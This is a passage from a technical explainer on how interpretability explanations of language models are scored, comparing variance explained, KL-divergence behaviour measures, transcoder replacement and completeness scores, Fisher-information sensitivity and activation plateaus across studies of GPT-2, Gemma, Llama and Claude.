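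A circuit can't be judged by faithfulness alone, because the whole model is perfectly faithful to itself. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* lists two further criteria from Wang and colleagues: minimality (the circuit contains no unneeded parts) and completeness (it leaves out nothing the model uses for the task). Both are harder to check than faithfulness, because testing either one means searching through many possible subsets of the components.

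Removing the other components can mean setting them to zero, to their average or to values from another prompt, so this step also requires choosing a baseline. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) cites Miller and colleagues, who found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method. Delisle and Tan describe a similar case, in which they traced distorted feature rankings to massive activations.

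### Replacing many layers at once

A high score for a splice at one layer shows that the network still works when every other layer is the original. Explaining the whole computation requires replacing something at every layer. Each later explanation then receives input distorted by earlier reconstructions, a kind of input it was not trained on.

*Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* tested this on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. The researchers replaced one layer's activation with a rebuilt one, ran the rest of the network, and used the later layers' autoencoders to rebuild the resulting activations. Errors at the later layers tended to rise. The rebuilding was especially poor at layer 9, whichever earlier layer's activation they had replaced.

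Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, went further and replaced a large part of the network at once. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate a computation instead of reconstructing an activation. A transcoder reads the input to one of the network's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers that work on each position separately, and predicts the output from a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on an 18-layer model, then ran the model with the transcoder's predictions in place of every MLP output and left attention unchanged.

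This replacement model chose the same most likely token as the original on 50% of test prompts, even though the transcoder's reconstruction error, averaged over layers, was only about 11.5% on a normalised scale. Small errors could accumulate to produce this result because the transcoder covers 17 MLPs. If replacing each one changed the top token on 4% of prompts, independently of the others and with no change ever undone, the two models would agree on 0.96¹⁷, or about 50%, of prompts. Real errors aren't independent, so this is only a rough illustration of how quickly they could add up.

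The 50% figure also depends on the choice of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, to leave out the boring cases. Agreement could well be higher on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict.

### Replacement models that add back their own errors

Because of this gap, Ameisen and colleagues do most of their analysis on a local replacement model, which they build separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record every MLP output *y*, and compute the transcoder's reconstruction *ŷ* and the error *e* = *y* − *ŷ*. The local replacement model outputs *ŷ* + *e* at each layer and position, with *e* held constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and the factors that normalise the activations.

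On that prompt, the local replacement model reproduces the original's output exactly, because *ŷ* + *e* = *y*. A transcoder with no features would also match it exactly, since *ŷ* would be zero and *e* would be the whole MLP output. So the exact match is not evidence that the features explain anything. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* also attributes the match to the error terms, which hold whatever the features failed to reconstruct.

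The match also doesn't carry over to other prompts. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same technique, describes the error terms as unique to the given input, so different text requires running the original model again to compute new ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* distinguishes this error-corrected model from a full replacement model, which uses the reconstructions without correction and can therefore get the output wrong.

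Even when their outputs match exactly, the two models may work in different ways. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change inside both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes in activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

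In some cases the error terms contain nearly everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, using scrambled spelling, and it refused. Almost all of the activity they traced on the scrambled words was in error terms. They couldn't work out what had triggered the refusal, even though the local replacement model reproduced it exactly.

### Replacement and completeness scores

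Although the error terms guarantee the right output, one can still measure how much the output depends on them. Ameisen and colleagues draw a graph for each prompt, with nodes for the input tokens, active features, error terms and possible outputs. Each connection has a weight that measures how strongly one node affects another. They take the absolute values of these weights and rescale them so that the weights into each node add up to 1. The strength of a path through the graph is the product of the weights along it.

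*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives clear definitions of the two scores that follow from this. The replacement score is the share of the influence running from input tokens to output that passes only through features. The completeness score looks at each node separately and takes the share of its input that comes from features or input tokens instead of error terms. It then averages over nodes, with more weight for nodes that affect the output more. (This is not the completeness that Wang and colleagues define for circuits.)

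Completeness and the replacement score differ when paths have several steps. Suppose an input token affects one feature, which affects a second feature, which affects the output, and that both features and the output each get 20% of their input from error terms. Completeness is 80%. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, because it counts only paths that include no error terms at any step. Adding more such steps lowers the replacement score but leaves completeness unchanged.

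For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The completeness scores are similar because the error terms supply about the same share of each node's input in both graphs, so differences in path length probably explain most of the gap in replacement scores. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. Raising each completeness score to the power of the corresponding path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the reported replacement scores.

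The 39% that Shi and colleagues quote for the 18-layer model is one minus 0.61, so it appears to describe a single prompt and not an average.

Simplifying a graph for human readers lowers its scores, because any node that researchers drop counts as error. On one prompt about an acronym, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with the default of 55 and 0.58 with 27.

Later work reports higher scores on other models. Transcoders trained with *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for cross-layer transcoders, reach a replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, and explain 70 to 80% of the variance. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder on the larger Qwen3-8B, in which the number of features used can vary by layer within a fixed total. Compared with a fixed number per layer, this reduced the unexplained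 variance only from 27.6% to 27.1%, but they report that it improved both graph scores. The gains were larger in the middle layers, where the fixed version left over 40% of the variance unexplained.

High scores on these measures don't guarantee a true account of how the model works. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders showed a seven-step path through features for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model uses the longer path, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it. But the shorter path helps the replacement score because error can enter in fewer places. *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* describes an example where the model's computation has two steps, yet a transcoder with only one step reconstructs it perfectly.

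The scores also don't reflect the gap left by frozen attention. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but didn't show how the model had picked out 1945, because that happened through attention. The research group OpenMOSS has since added interpretable attention components to these graphs, and the interpretability platform Neuronpedia (2026) supports them for Qwen3-1.7B.

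An unexplained network can get a perfect score. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) point out in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that the original MLPs have a replacement score of 1.0 because they contain no reconstruction error, even though they are what the researchers set out to explain. The same study shows that different behaviour scores can favour different methods. In Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the most active MLP neurons and adding a trained linear correction gave a lower KL divergence than transcoders did. But in graphs with 10 to 100 active features per token, some transcoders had higher replacement scores than the neurons.

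### The inputs and the definition of behaviour

A score can change greatly with the inputs, even if the network and the explanation stay the same. The GPT-2 autoencoders in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* were trained on passages of 128 tokens. When tested on passages of up to 1,024 tokens, they reconstructed the activations and preserved GPT-2's behaviour reasonably well for the first 128 positions. At later positions, both the reconstruction error and the extra loss rose sharply, especially in the early layers.

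The same researchers also used Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Without a splice, GPT-2 small got 26.6% of 1,000 questions right. Splicing at layer 10 or layer 11 gave about the same loss on these questions, but accuracy was lower at layer 11. On some questions, the splice reduced the probability of the right word, but the network still predicted it because the splice reduced the probability of competing words even more.

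How much of the network researchers need to explain also depends on which part of the output they want to reproduce. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, looked for the set of components of a given size that best approximates a model's output. A small set, mostly from early layers, was enough to reproduce the most likely tokens. Researchers who define behaviour as the top few predictions could therefore report that a small part of the network explains almost all of it, but they would need more components to reproduce the full distribution. A percentage of behaviour explained has a definite meaning only for the chosen inputs and output measure.

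## What connects the two: the output's sensitivity to each direction

If we measure the change in behaviour with KL divergence, a short formula relates the damage from a splice to the remainder. Variance explained weights a remainder of a given length the same in every direction, while KL divergence gives more weight to directions that strongly affect the output. The formula is exact only in the limit of very small remainders, and real explanations often leave larger ones.

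### From a small remainder to a change in the output

Splicing changes the activation from *a* to *a* − *e*, where *e* is the remainder. The later layers turn this into a change in every token's score, which we can write as *δ*(*t*) for token *t*. To get probabilities, the network takes the exponential of each score and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If a token's original probability was *P*(*t*), its new probability *Q*(*t*) is therefore *P*(*t*) × exp(*δ*(*t*)), divided by the sum of that product over all tokens. Putting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

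KL(*P*‖*Q*) = ln(average of exp(*δ*)) − average of *δ*

Both averages run over the possible next tokens, weighted by their original probabilities. When the changes are small, exp(*δ*) is close to 1 + *δ* + *δ*²/2, and the right-hand side reduces to half the variance of *δ*:

KL(*P*‖*Q*) ≈ ½ × (average of *δ*² − (average of *δ*)²)

Raising every score by the same amount gives a variance of zero, as it should, since it changes no probabilities. Suppose two tokens have a probability of 50% each and the splice raises one token's score by 0.2. The variance is 0.01, so the divergence is about 0.005 nats. If the original probabilities were 99% and 1%, the same change would produce a divergence of only about 0.0002 nats. The same error can therefore cause a much larger divergence on one input than on another, depending on how confident the network's prediction is.

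The scores change roughly in proportion to a small remainder, so halving *e* halves *δ* and cuts the divergence to a quarter. The rates of change of every score with respect to every number in the activation form a matrix, the Jacobian *J*. Combining *J* with the token probabilities gives another matrix, *F*, and the formula becomes

KL(*P*‖*Q*) ≈ ½ *e*ᵀ*Fe*

The expression *e*ᵀ*Fe* is the sum of the products of every pair of numbers in *e*, each weighted by the matching entry of *F*. *F* is the Fisher information of the output, "pulled back" to the activation. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for the intermediate layers of a transformer.

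The formula has no term proportional to *e* because the divergence is zero when *e* is zero and can never be negative, so its slope at that point must be zero. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses this fact to show that *F* is the exact curvature of the divergence at that point, although computing it takes only the slopes in *J*. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) points out that the order of the two distributions doesn't matter at this level of approximation. The disagreement between KL scores that use different orders comes from larger changes.

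By the formula, a change of length *c* along a single direction changes the output by ½ × *s* × *c*², where *s* is the output's sensitivity to that direction. *F* always has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and the effects of changes along them add up. The output's sensitivity to each eigenvector is the corresponding eigenvalue of *F*.

This version covers one position and one prediction. A splice usually replaces the activations at every position, and errors at different positions can reinforce each other or cancel out in a later prediction. The same formula applies if *e* is one long vector containing the remainders from all positions, but *F* is then much larger.

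### A worked example with three directions

Suppose an activation varies independently along three directions, A, B and C, and that the formula holds exactly. Replacing the value along one direction with its average produces an average squared error equal to the variance along that direction, so the output degrades by half the variance times the sensitivity.

| Direction | Variance | Sensitivity | Cost of removing it |
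|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.01 | 0.45 nats |
| B | 9 | 0.1 | 0.45 nats |
| C | 1 | 4 | 2.0 nats |

Removing all three raises the loss by 2.9 nats. An explanation that reproduces A and B exactly but omits C accounts for 99% of the variance. However, it leaves 2.0 nats of that increase, so it explains only 31% of the behaviour, with mean ablation as the baseline. An explanation of C alone would account for 1% of the variance and 69% of the behaviour.

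The two scores would agree if the output were equally sensitive to all three directions. They would also agree if the explanation left the same share of each direction unexplained. Rebuilding 99% of the variance of A, of B and of C, for example, gives 99% on both measures despite the very different sensitivities. In general, with *v* for a direction's variance, *s* for its sensitivity and *r* for the share of its variance that the explanation misses, the unexplained shares are

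variance: sum of *v* × *r* ÷ sum of *v*

behaviour: sum of *s* × *v* × *r* ÷ sum of *s* × *v*

The two scores are equal exactly when *s* and *r* are uncorrelated across directions, with each direction weighted by its variance. The behaviour score is lower than the variance score when the explanation does worst on the directions the output is most sensitive to, and higher when it does best on them.

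If we know only the length of the remainder, the largest and smallest eigenvalues of *F* limit how much damage it can do:

½ × smallest eigenvalue × ‖*e*‖² ≤ ½ *e*ᵀ*Fe* ≤ ½ × largest eigenvalue × ‖*e*‖²

In the example, a remainder with a squared length of 1 causes an error of between 0.005 nats, if it lies along A, and 2 nats, if it lies along C. An explanation that covers 99% of the variance could therefore leave between 0.2% and 69% of the behaviour unexplained.

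### How uneven the sensitivities are in real models

For GPT-2 small, the eigenvalues of *F* span a far wider range than in the example. Wang and colleagues computed *F* exactly at four layers, for 100 pieces of text per layer. The largest eigenvalue was typically about 95 million times the smallest at layer 3 and 49 million times at layer 11. With a range this wide, the bounds put almost no limit on how much a given share of variance could matter for behaviour.

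They also compared *F* with the closest matrix that gives every direction the same sensitivity, as variance explained does. The two differed by about 98 to 99.6% of *F*'s size, depending on the layer. Another of their measures, the effective rank, would be 768 if all of GPT-2's directions mattered equally and 1 if only one mattered. Its median was 18 at layer 3, 29 at layer 6, 117 at layer 9 and 131 at layer 11.

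The corresponding figures for Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B are between 3 and 6, out of 4,096 dimensions. But calculating *F* in full took too much compute for these models, so Wang and colleagues approximated it with 50 directions. This limited the result to at most 50, which makes it hard to compare with the GPT-2 figures.

Each measurement is for a single context, and the sensitive directions can differ between contexts. An explanation of GPT-2's layer 3 meant for a large body of text has to cover the directions that matter anywhere in that text, so it may need more than 18.

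Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, point out that two activations can be close together in ordinary distance, which standard autoencoders are trained to reduce, but far apart in their effect on the output. They did not compute *F* in their experiments, so they do not estimate the effect of this mismatch.

### Autoencoder errors compared with random errors

One can test whether an autoencoder's errors fall in sensitive directions, without computing *F*, by comparing their effect on the output with that of random errors of the same length. If a random error is equally likely to point in any direction, its expected effect is half its squared length times the average sensitivity. Dividing the effect of the autoencoder's error by the average effect of the random errors therefore gives the sensitivity along the autoencoder's error as a multiple of the average.

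Gurnee did this in a 2024 experiment on GPT-2 small, using about 2 million tokens of text. He replaced the original activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, then separately with a random point at the same distance from the original. For the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the next-token distribution 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points, depending on the layer. For autoencoders trained on the outputs of attention layers, the range was 0.9 to 1.7 times. This smaller gap is less surprising, since these replacements affect only what one layer adds.

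In the three-direction example, the average sensitivity is 1.37, so an error along C affects the output 2.9 times as much as a random error of the same length. GPT-2's ratios are in the same range, but many mixtures of more and less sensitive directions could give the same ratios, so they don't show that its autoencoders omit something like C entirely.

Gurnee considered several explanations for the gap. The reconstructions tend to be slightly shorter than the originals, but correcting for this did not remove the gap. The autoencoder might also make related errors at many positions that add up, while random errors partly cancel. Gurnee tested this by splicing at a single position, and the reconstruction still did more than twice as much damage as the random point.

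The results also varied widely around the average. He compared each reconstruction with 500 random points drawn for the same token. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random point, but many others did far more. He found no clear pattern in which tokens were affected, though the same tokens tended to have large gaps at several layers.

### Random errors shaped like real activations

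Gurnee pointed out a weakness in his own baseline. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, but the random noise is not adjusted for this. Most of the noise lies in directions where real activations vary little, and the later layers may respond very little to changes there. An autoencoder's errors are more likely to lie in directions where real activations vary a lot, so they could do more damage than random noise without being unusually bad.

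A fairer baseline would use noise with the same covariance as the activations, so that it is larger in directions where the activations vary more. Heimersheim and Mendel had already tried something similar, moving each activation towards an artificial one drawn from a distribution with a realistic mean and covariance. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found that moving towards another activation also subtracts part of the original, which alone changes the output a lot. They instead used the difference between two artificial activations as the direction of the noise, and in another version, the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the data.

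Lee and Heimersheim confirmed Gurnee's result with his original baseline. With either new baseline, most of the gap disappeared, and at layer 6 the autoencoders' errors did about the same damage as the covariance-matched noise. The match was less consistent at other layers, and they did not explain the differences between layers. Gurnee's ratios therefore mostly seem to show that GPT-2 is more sensitive to directions along which its activations vary than to arbitrary ones.

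The new baseline is also better suited to comparing the two scores. Noise with the activations' covariance has an expected effect on the output of half its squared length times the *variance-weighted* average sensitivity. If an autoencoder's errors affect the output as much as this noise does, the formula implies that the unexplained share of behaviour equals the unexplained share of variance. The layer 6 results therefore suggest that the two scores would be close there, if the formula held for changes as large as mean ablation.

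In the three-direction example, comparing against covariance-matched noise makes the explanation that omits C look much worse. The variance-weighted average sensitivity is only 0.058, because A holds most of the variance and hardly affects the output. An error along C therefore does 69 times as much damage as covariance-matched noise, but only 2.9 times as much as ordinary random noise. (The 69 is also the ratio of the explanation's unexplained share of behaviour, 69%, to its unexplained share of variance, 1%.) Matching the covariance has the opposite effect in GPT-2, where it makes the autoencoder look better, because the high-variance directions there are relatively sensitive.

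Massive activations could distort this baseline, because if PC1 held nearly all the variance, noise with matching covariance would lie mostly along PC1. The version with real activations is less affected, since few randomly chosen pairs of tokens include a massive activation. The two versions gave almost the same results, so massive activations probably didn't close the gap.

### How much of the error is predictable

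Even if autoencoder errors do only as much damage as realistic noise, they can be partly predicted from the original activation. Engels and colleagues tested this with autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map from activations to errors on 150,000 tokens and tested it on another 97,000. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the autoencoder. Predicting only the squared length of the error worked better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variance.

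Shrinkage, where the autoencoder returns the activation at slightly too small a scale, accounts for at most some of the predictable error. If it accounted for all of it, the predictable error would point in the same direction as the activation, but the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5. Engels and colleagues think that the autoencoders are failing to learn whole groups of directions. The map predicted less of the error in larger autoencoders, which fits this explanation because larger autoencoders have room for more directions.

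The unpredictable part, by contrast, stayed about the same size in the middle layers as the autoencoders grew, as long as the number of active features was fixed. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part separately, the one for the unpredictable part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part. The features learned from the unpredictable part were also somewhat harder to describe in words.

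The link between variance and behaviour depends on whether the two parts of the error do different amounts of damage for their size. Engels and colleagues tested this at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B by adding one part of the error back to the reconstruction and measuring how much of the lost performance returned. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the predictable part may have restored slightly more, so in this test the size of an error was a reasonable guide to its effect on performance.

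That is fairly weak evidence against a large gap between the two scores in this model. Each part of the error spreads over a great many directions, so the output can be about equally sensitive to two parts on average even if its sensitivity to individual directions varies enormously. The test also used prediction loss, which can miss changes that KL divergence would detect.

### Tests on larger models

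Gurnee's comparison used GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, so it would be useful to know whether larger models give the same result. The Gemma experiment by Engels and colleagues is similar, but it compares two parts of an autoencoder's error with each other, not with random noise. More recent experiments test the formula in other ways.

Wang and colleagues used *F* to change a model's behaviour with as few side effects as possible. Their method is a form of activation steering, in which researchers add a vector to an activation to change the output, for example from "run" to "runs". Many vectors can produce the same shift. If *F* correctly measures how much each vector changes the output, researchers should be able to use it to find the one that disturbs the rest of the output least.

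They compared this method with an otherwise identical one that treated the output as equally sensitive to all directions, adjusting both to produce the same shift. At the median, the version without *F* disturbed the other tokens' probabilities 1.3 times as much in GPT-2 small, 1.8 times as much in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 times as much in Qwen3-8B. The results varied widely, and in Llama the version without *F* disturbed them less in about 30% of cases.

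The figures for the two larger models cover only early and middle layers. At the deepest layers tested, about three-quarters of the way through, the advantage was no longer statistically significant and the sensitivities were less uneven. So the formula also helps in models of this size, but how much depends on the layer. The tests cover three kinds of verb ending. They show that *F* helps choose between directions, but they don't show that it predicts the full effect of an autoencoder's errors.

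### Plateaus and sudden jumps

The formula can fail badly when the remainder isn't small. In the two-coordinate network, an extreme case, only the sign of *y* matters, so a tiny change in *y* has no effect unless *y* is almost exactly zero. The sensitivity to *y* is therefore zero on practically every input, and the formula wrongly predicts that deleting *y* does no harm.

In a smoother version of the example, a network outputs "yes" with 95% probability when *y* is well above zero and with 5% probability when it is well below, with a steep change in between. If *y* is 2 and the explanation puts it at 1, the output doesn't change. If the explanation puts it at −1, the KL divergence is 2.65 nats. The formula predicts a divergence of about zero in both cases, because it uses only the slope at the original activation, which is about zero. When *y* starts at zero, the formula instead overestimates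 the divergence for large errors. The slope is steep there, so the predicted divergence keeps growing with the square of the error, even though the real output soon stops changing.

Trained language models often behave like this. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last token. Early in GPT-2 Large, they gradually moved the activation at that token from its value for the first prompt to its value for the second. For some pairs, the output changed steadily. For others, it barely changed at first, then switched quickly to the second prompt's output and stayed there. Shinkle and Heimersheim call the flat stretches plateaus.

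Each layer made the plateaus flatter and the switch sharper. When Shinkle and Heimersheim held the MLP outputs fixed, the plateaus disappeared, whereas holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. They also measured the overall size of each MLP's Jacobian along the path and found that it spiked at the switch. Since *F* depends on the Jacobian, a value of *F* computed on a plateau does not show how the output changes at the plateau's edge.

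In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), Janiak and colleagues found that these regions develop during training and are absent in networks with random weights. Prompts with different meanings tended to fall in different regions. The boundaries between regions became sharper with more training and in larger models. If they keep getting sharper as models grow, the formula could be less reliable for the larger models that people most want to explain.

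A remainder must be short enough to stay on a plateau, but its length shrinks only with the square root of the unexplained variance. Explaining 90% of the variance leaves a remainder about 32% as long as the typical distance from the average activation, and explaining 99% still leaves one 10% as long.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) measured how far an activation had to move before the jump in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. At layer 1 of GPT-2 small, the jump came after an average distance of about 21 when they moved towards another real activation, and about 26 when they moved towards an artificial one with realistic covariance. Some of that difference may come from the flaw that Lee and Heimersheim identified, since both movements subtract part of the original activation. The starting point and target were about 40 apart on average, which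 puts the typical distance from the mean activation at roughly 40 ÷ √2, or 28.

On these figures, an explanation that covers 90% of the variance would leave a remainder of length 9, well short of the jump, while mean ablation would move the activation past the jump. The explanation would then recover more than 90% of the behaviour, because errors of that size barely change the network's output. This estimate is rough because an autoencoder's errors point in different directions and splicing normally affects every position. But it suggests that plateaus can raise the behaviour score above the variance score, even if the explanation isn't especially good at finding what the network uses.

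Giglemiani and colleagues also built artificial activations by combining autoencoder features in realistic ways, and found weaker plateaus around these than around real activations. An explanation that gets the features slightly wrong could therefore produce a rebuilt activation at a point where further errors change the output more than they would near the real one.

Averaging over many inputs can hide the jumps, because the average KL divergence rises smoothly if each input jumps at a different distance. In Lee and Heimersheim's experiments, the average curves for autoencoder errors stayed low at first and then rose more like a straight line than the parabola the formula predicts. For autoencoders trained to preserve the output, the curves stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. Part of the variation Gurnee found between tokens could come from reconstructions that cross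 an edge on some inputs but not others, though nobody has tested this directly.

Wang and colleagues calculated a distance within which the formula is guaranteed to be accurate. This distance is conservative because it is based on the worst case for the least sensitive direction. In small artificial networks, their steering steps were typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than this distance, but the directions they chose using *F* were still almost identical to the best possible ones, with cosine similarities of at least 0.997. So *F* can remain useful for ranking directions at distances where it no longer reliably estimates the effect on the output in nats. A splicing test is a safer way to measure that effect.

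### Errors spread over many directions

The formula also implies that if the output is equally sensitive to two perpendicular eigenvectors of *F*, an error split evenly between them should do the same damage as an error of the same length along either one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* on six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

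They turned an early activation towards a chosen direction, without changing its length, and recorded the angle at which activations near the end of the network had moved past a threshold. Then they repeated this with mixtures of two directions. Some of the directions represented a concept, such as gender. They found these directions by comparing average activations on prompts like "He ran home" and "She ran home".

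To describe the results, they assumed that each direction contributes to the response in proportion to its share of the error raised to some power *p*. The formula corresponds to *p* = 2. Random directions and directions of high variance gave values of *p* close to 2, concept directions gave about 2.3, and autoencoder features fell in between. Mixtures of concept directions were therefore less damaging than the formula predicts.

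If the output is equally sensitive to two directions, a *p* of 2.3 means that an error mixing them evenly has to be only about 5% longer than an error along one of them to have the same effect. If the same rule held for an even mixture of 100 directions, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not test, the error would have to be 35% longer. An explanation that gets many features slightly wrong could then do noticeably less damage than one that omits a single feature, even if both leave the same amount of variance unexplained and the output is equally sensitive to all the features.

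## Why features that matter can take up little variance

A direction with little variance can still have a large effect on the output if the later layers are sensitive enough to it. To find out whether training produces such directions, researchers have built small networks knowing exactly what each one had to compute. A team at Anthropic has since looked for these directions in a large language model, where nobody has a list of the right features to check against.

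### An easy feature and a hard one in the same network

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to answer two yes-or-no questions about a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was whether one specific input was a 1, and the hard question was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The remaining 27 inputs were noise. Each question had its own output, and the answer to one gave no information about the answer to the other. By the end of training, the networks answered both questions correctly on every test example.

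They then looked at the last layer before the output. For each feature, they fitted a linear regression that predicted the activations from the feature's value, and recorded the share of the activation variance it explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up aimed at neuroscientists, puts the easy feature's share at over 50% and the hard feature's at around 5%. An explanation that left out the hard feature would therefore lose only about 5% of the variance, but a network running on it would answer one of its two questions no better than chance.

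A regression can also pick up patterns that the network doesn't use, so Lampinen and colleagues tested whether changing the activations changed the network's answers. They took the activation that the regression predicts when a feature is present, subtracted the one it predicts when the feature is absent, and added multiples of this difference to the network's activations. Adding multiples of the easy feature's difference flipped the easy answer on every test example without changing any hard answers. Doing the same with the hard feature's difference flipped the hard answers and left the easy ones alone, unless the multiple was extremely large.

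Flipping the hard answers took smaller steps, which fits the variance figures. Each feature is present half the time, so a tenfold gap in variance means that the easy feature's difference vector is √10, or about 3.2, times as long as the hard feature's. If the network is equally confident in both answers, its output must be about ten times as sensitive to the hard direction, per unit of squared change, which makes up for the lower variance.

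### Why the easy feature takes up more of the variance

Learning order explains part of the gap. The network learns the easy feature almost immediately, and even before training, that feature can be decoded from the last layer with at least 98% accuracy. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still took up more variance.

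A network can also compute a hard feature in more ways. To work out whether exactly one of two inputs is on, it can check for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods have different intermediate steps, so the activity behind a hard answer can be spread over many directions that don't line up with the answer. To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues measured the variance explained by all 16 possible patterns of the four hard inputs, instead of just by the answer. A large gap remained when the network had learned both features together, but it disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first.

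So the 5% is the share of variance for the hard *answer*, and the computation that leads up to it takes up more variance. Whether to include that computation depends on what one means by the feature.

A feature's variance can also change while the network's ability to compute it stays the same. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned to compute it, and grew most while the network was getting better at the hard one. Rare features took up less variance than common ones of the same difficulty, even though the network got both right. Lampinen and colleagues suggest this is because rare features receive fewer training updates, so the network learns them later. But some of the difference is arithmetic, since a feature present in 10% of examples has only 36% as much variance as one that is present in 50% and shifts the activation equally far.

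Easy features usually take up the most variance, but there are exceptions. In image networks without residual connections, colour, the easiest feature, took up most of the variance, but in ResNets, which have residual connections, shape took up more, even though colour was still the easiest to learn. When each image had more objects and each question had only two possible answers, colour and texture took up more in the ResNets too. In some of the small networks, the hard feature took up slightly more variance than the easy one when training combined dropout (randomly switching off units) with the popular Adam method. In transformers, features that the model had to output earlier tended to take up more variance.

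Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that all of these are toy networks trained on artificial data. If they had not chosen the features themselves, they could not have shown that variance was misleading. They also don't claim that high-variance features are unimportant. They trained new classifiers on the activations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. Variance can therefore influence what a later stage of training learns to use, even if it is a poor measure of what the present network needs.

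### What the top principal components leave out

Researchers often plot activations along the first two principal components to see what a network represents. For the network with two questions, this plot shows two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The hard feature has no visible effect, so the network seems to be doing something very simple. The hard feature appears in the third component, but it moved to later and later components as Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on more easy features.

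They also had the network answer using only the top components. With two components, it got every easy question right, but it was at chance on the hard question until they kept at least four. Deleting the top components instead damaged the hard feature less than the easy one.

*Variance Is Not Importance* contains a similar test on GPT-2. Its author, Samuel Salfati, kept only the top principal components of the residual stream in blocks 3 to 8 and measured perplexity on held-out text:

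| Directions kept (of 768) | Share of variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 100% | 47 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |

Dropping the last 0.1% of the variance raises prediction loss by 1.1 nats, and dropping the last 5% raises it by 4.3 nats. These figures come from a single-author preprint from a company, fraQtl AI Research, that used only 16 held-out text samples. But Quemy's separate test at GPT-2's final layer supports the same conclusion.

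The table shows that directions can account for 95% of the variance without accounting for 95% of the behaviour. It doesn't show that the discarded directions matter more than the eight Salfati kept, because he didn't try keeping a different eight. Keeping any eight of the 768 directions would probably ruin GPT-2's performance.

His explanation for the damage also has a gap. He treats a direction's importance as its variance times its sensitivity, which agrees with the formula for small remainders. He reports that adding a little noise along any one principal component did about the same harm, and concludes that importance is spread broadly over all 768 directions. But if sensitivity is the same along every component, importance is proportional to variance, and keeping 95% of the variance should preserve about 95% of the behaviour.

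Massive activations probably account for much of the discrepancy, because GPT-2's top components mainly describe the few tokens that have them. For an ordinary token, keeping only eight components may delete nearly everything that distinguishes it from the average, and the formula applies only to much smaller errors. The noise test could also have missed real differences in sensitivity. A principal component can mix very sensitive directions with insensitive ones, so the components can have similar average sensitivity even when the underlying sensitivities are as uneven as Wang and colleagues found.

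Salfati also compared the 128 highest-variance directions in the middle of Mistral 7B with the 128 that best predict the activations of its last block, and found an overlap of 4%. Two random sets of 128 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 3%, if overlap means the share of one set that lies within the other. His result therefore suggests little or no relationship between a direction's variance and how well it predicts those activations, rather than that high-variance directions are unusually poor predictors.

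### Directions for words the model could say

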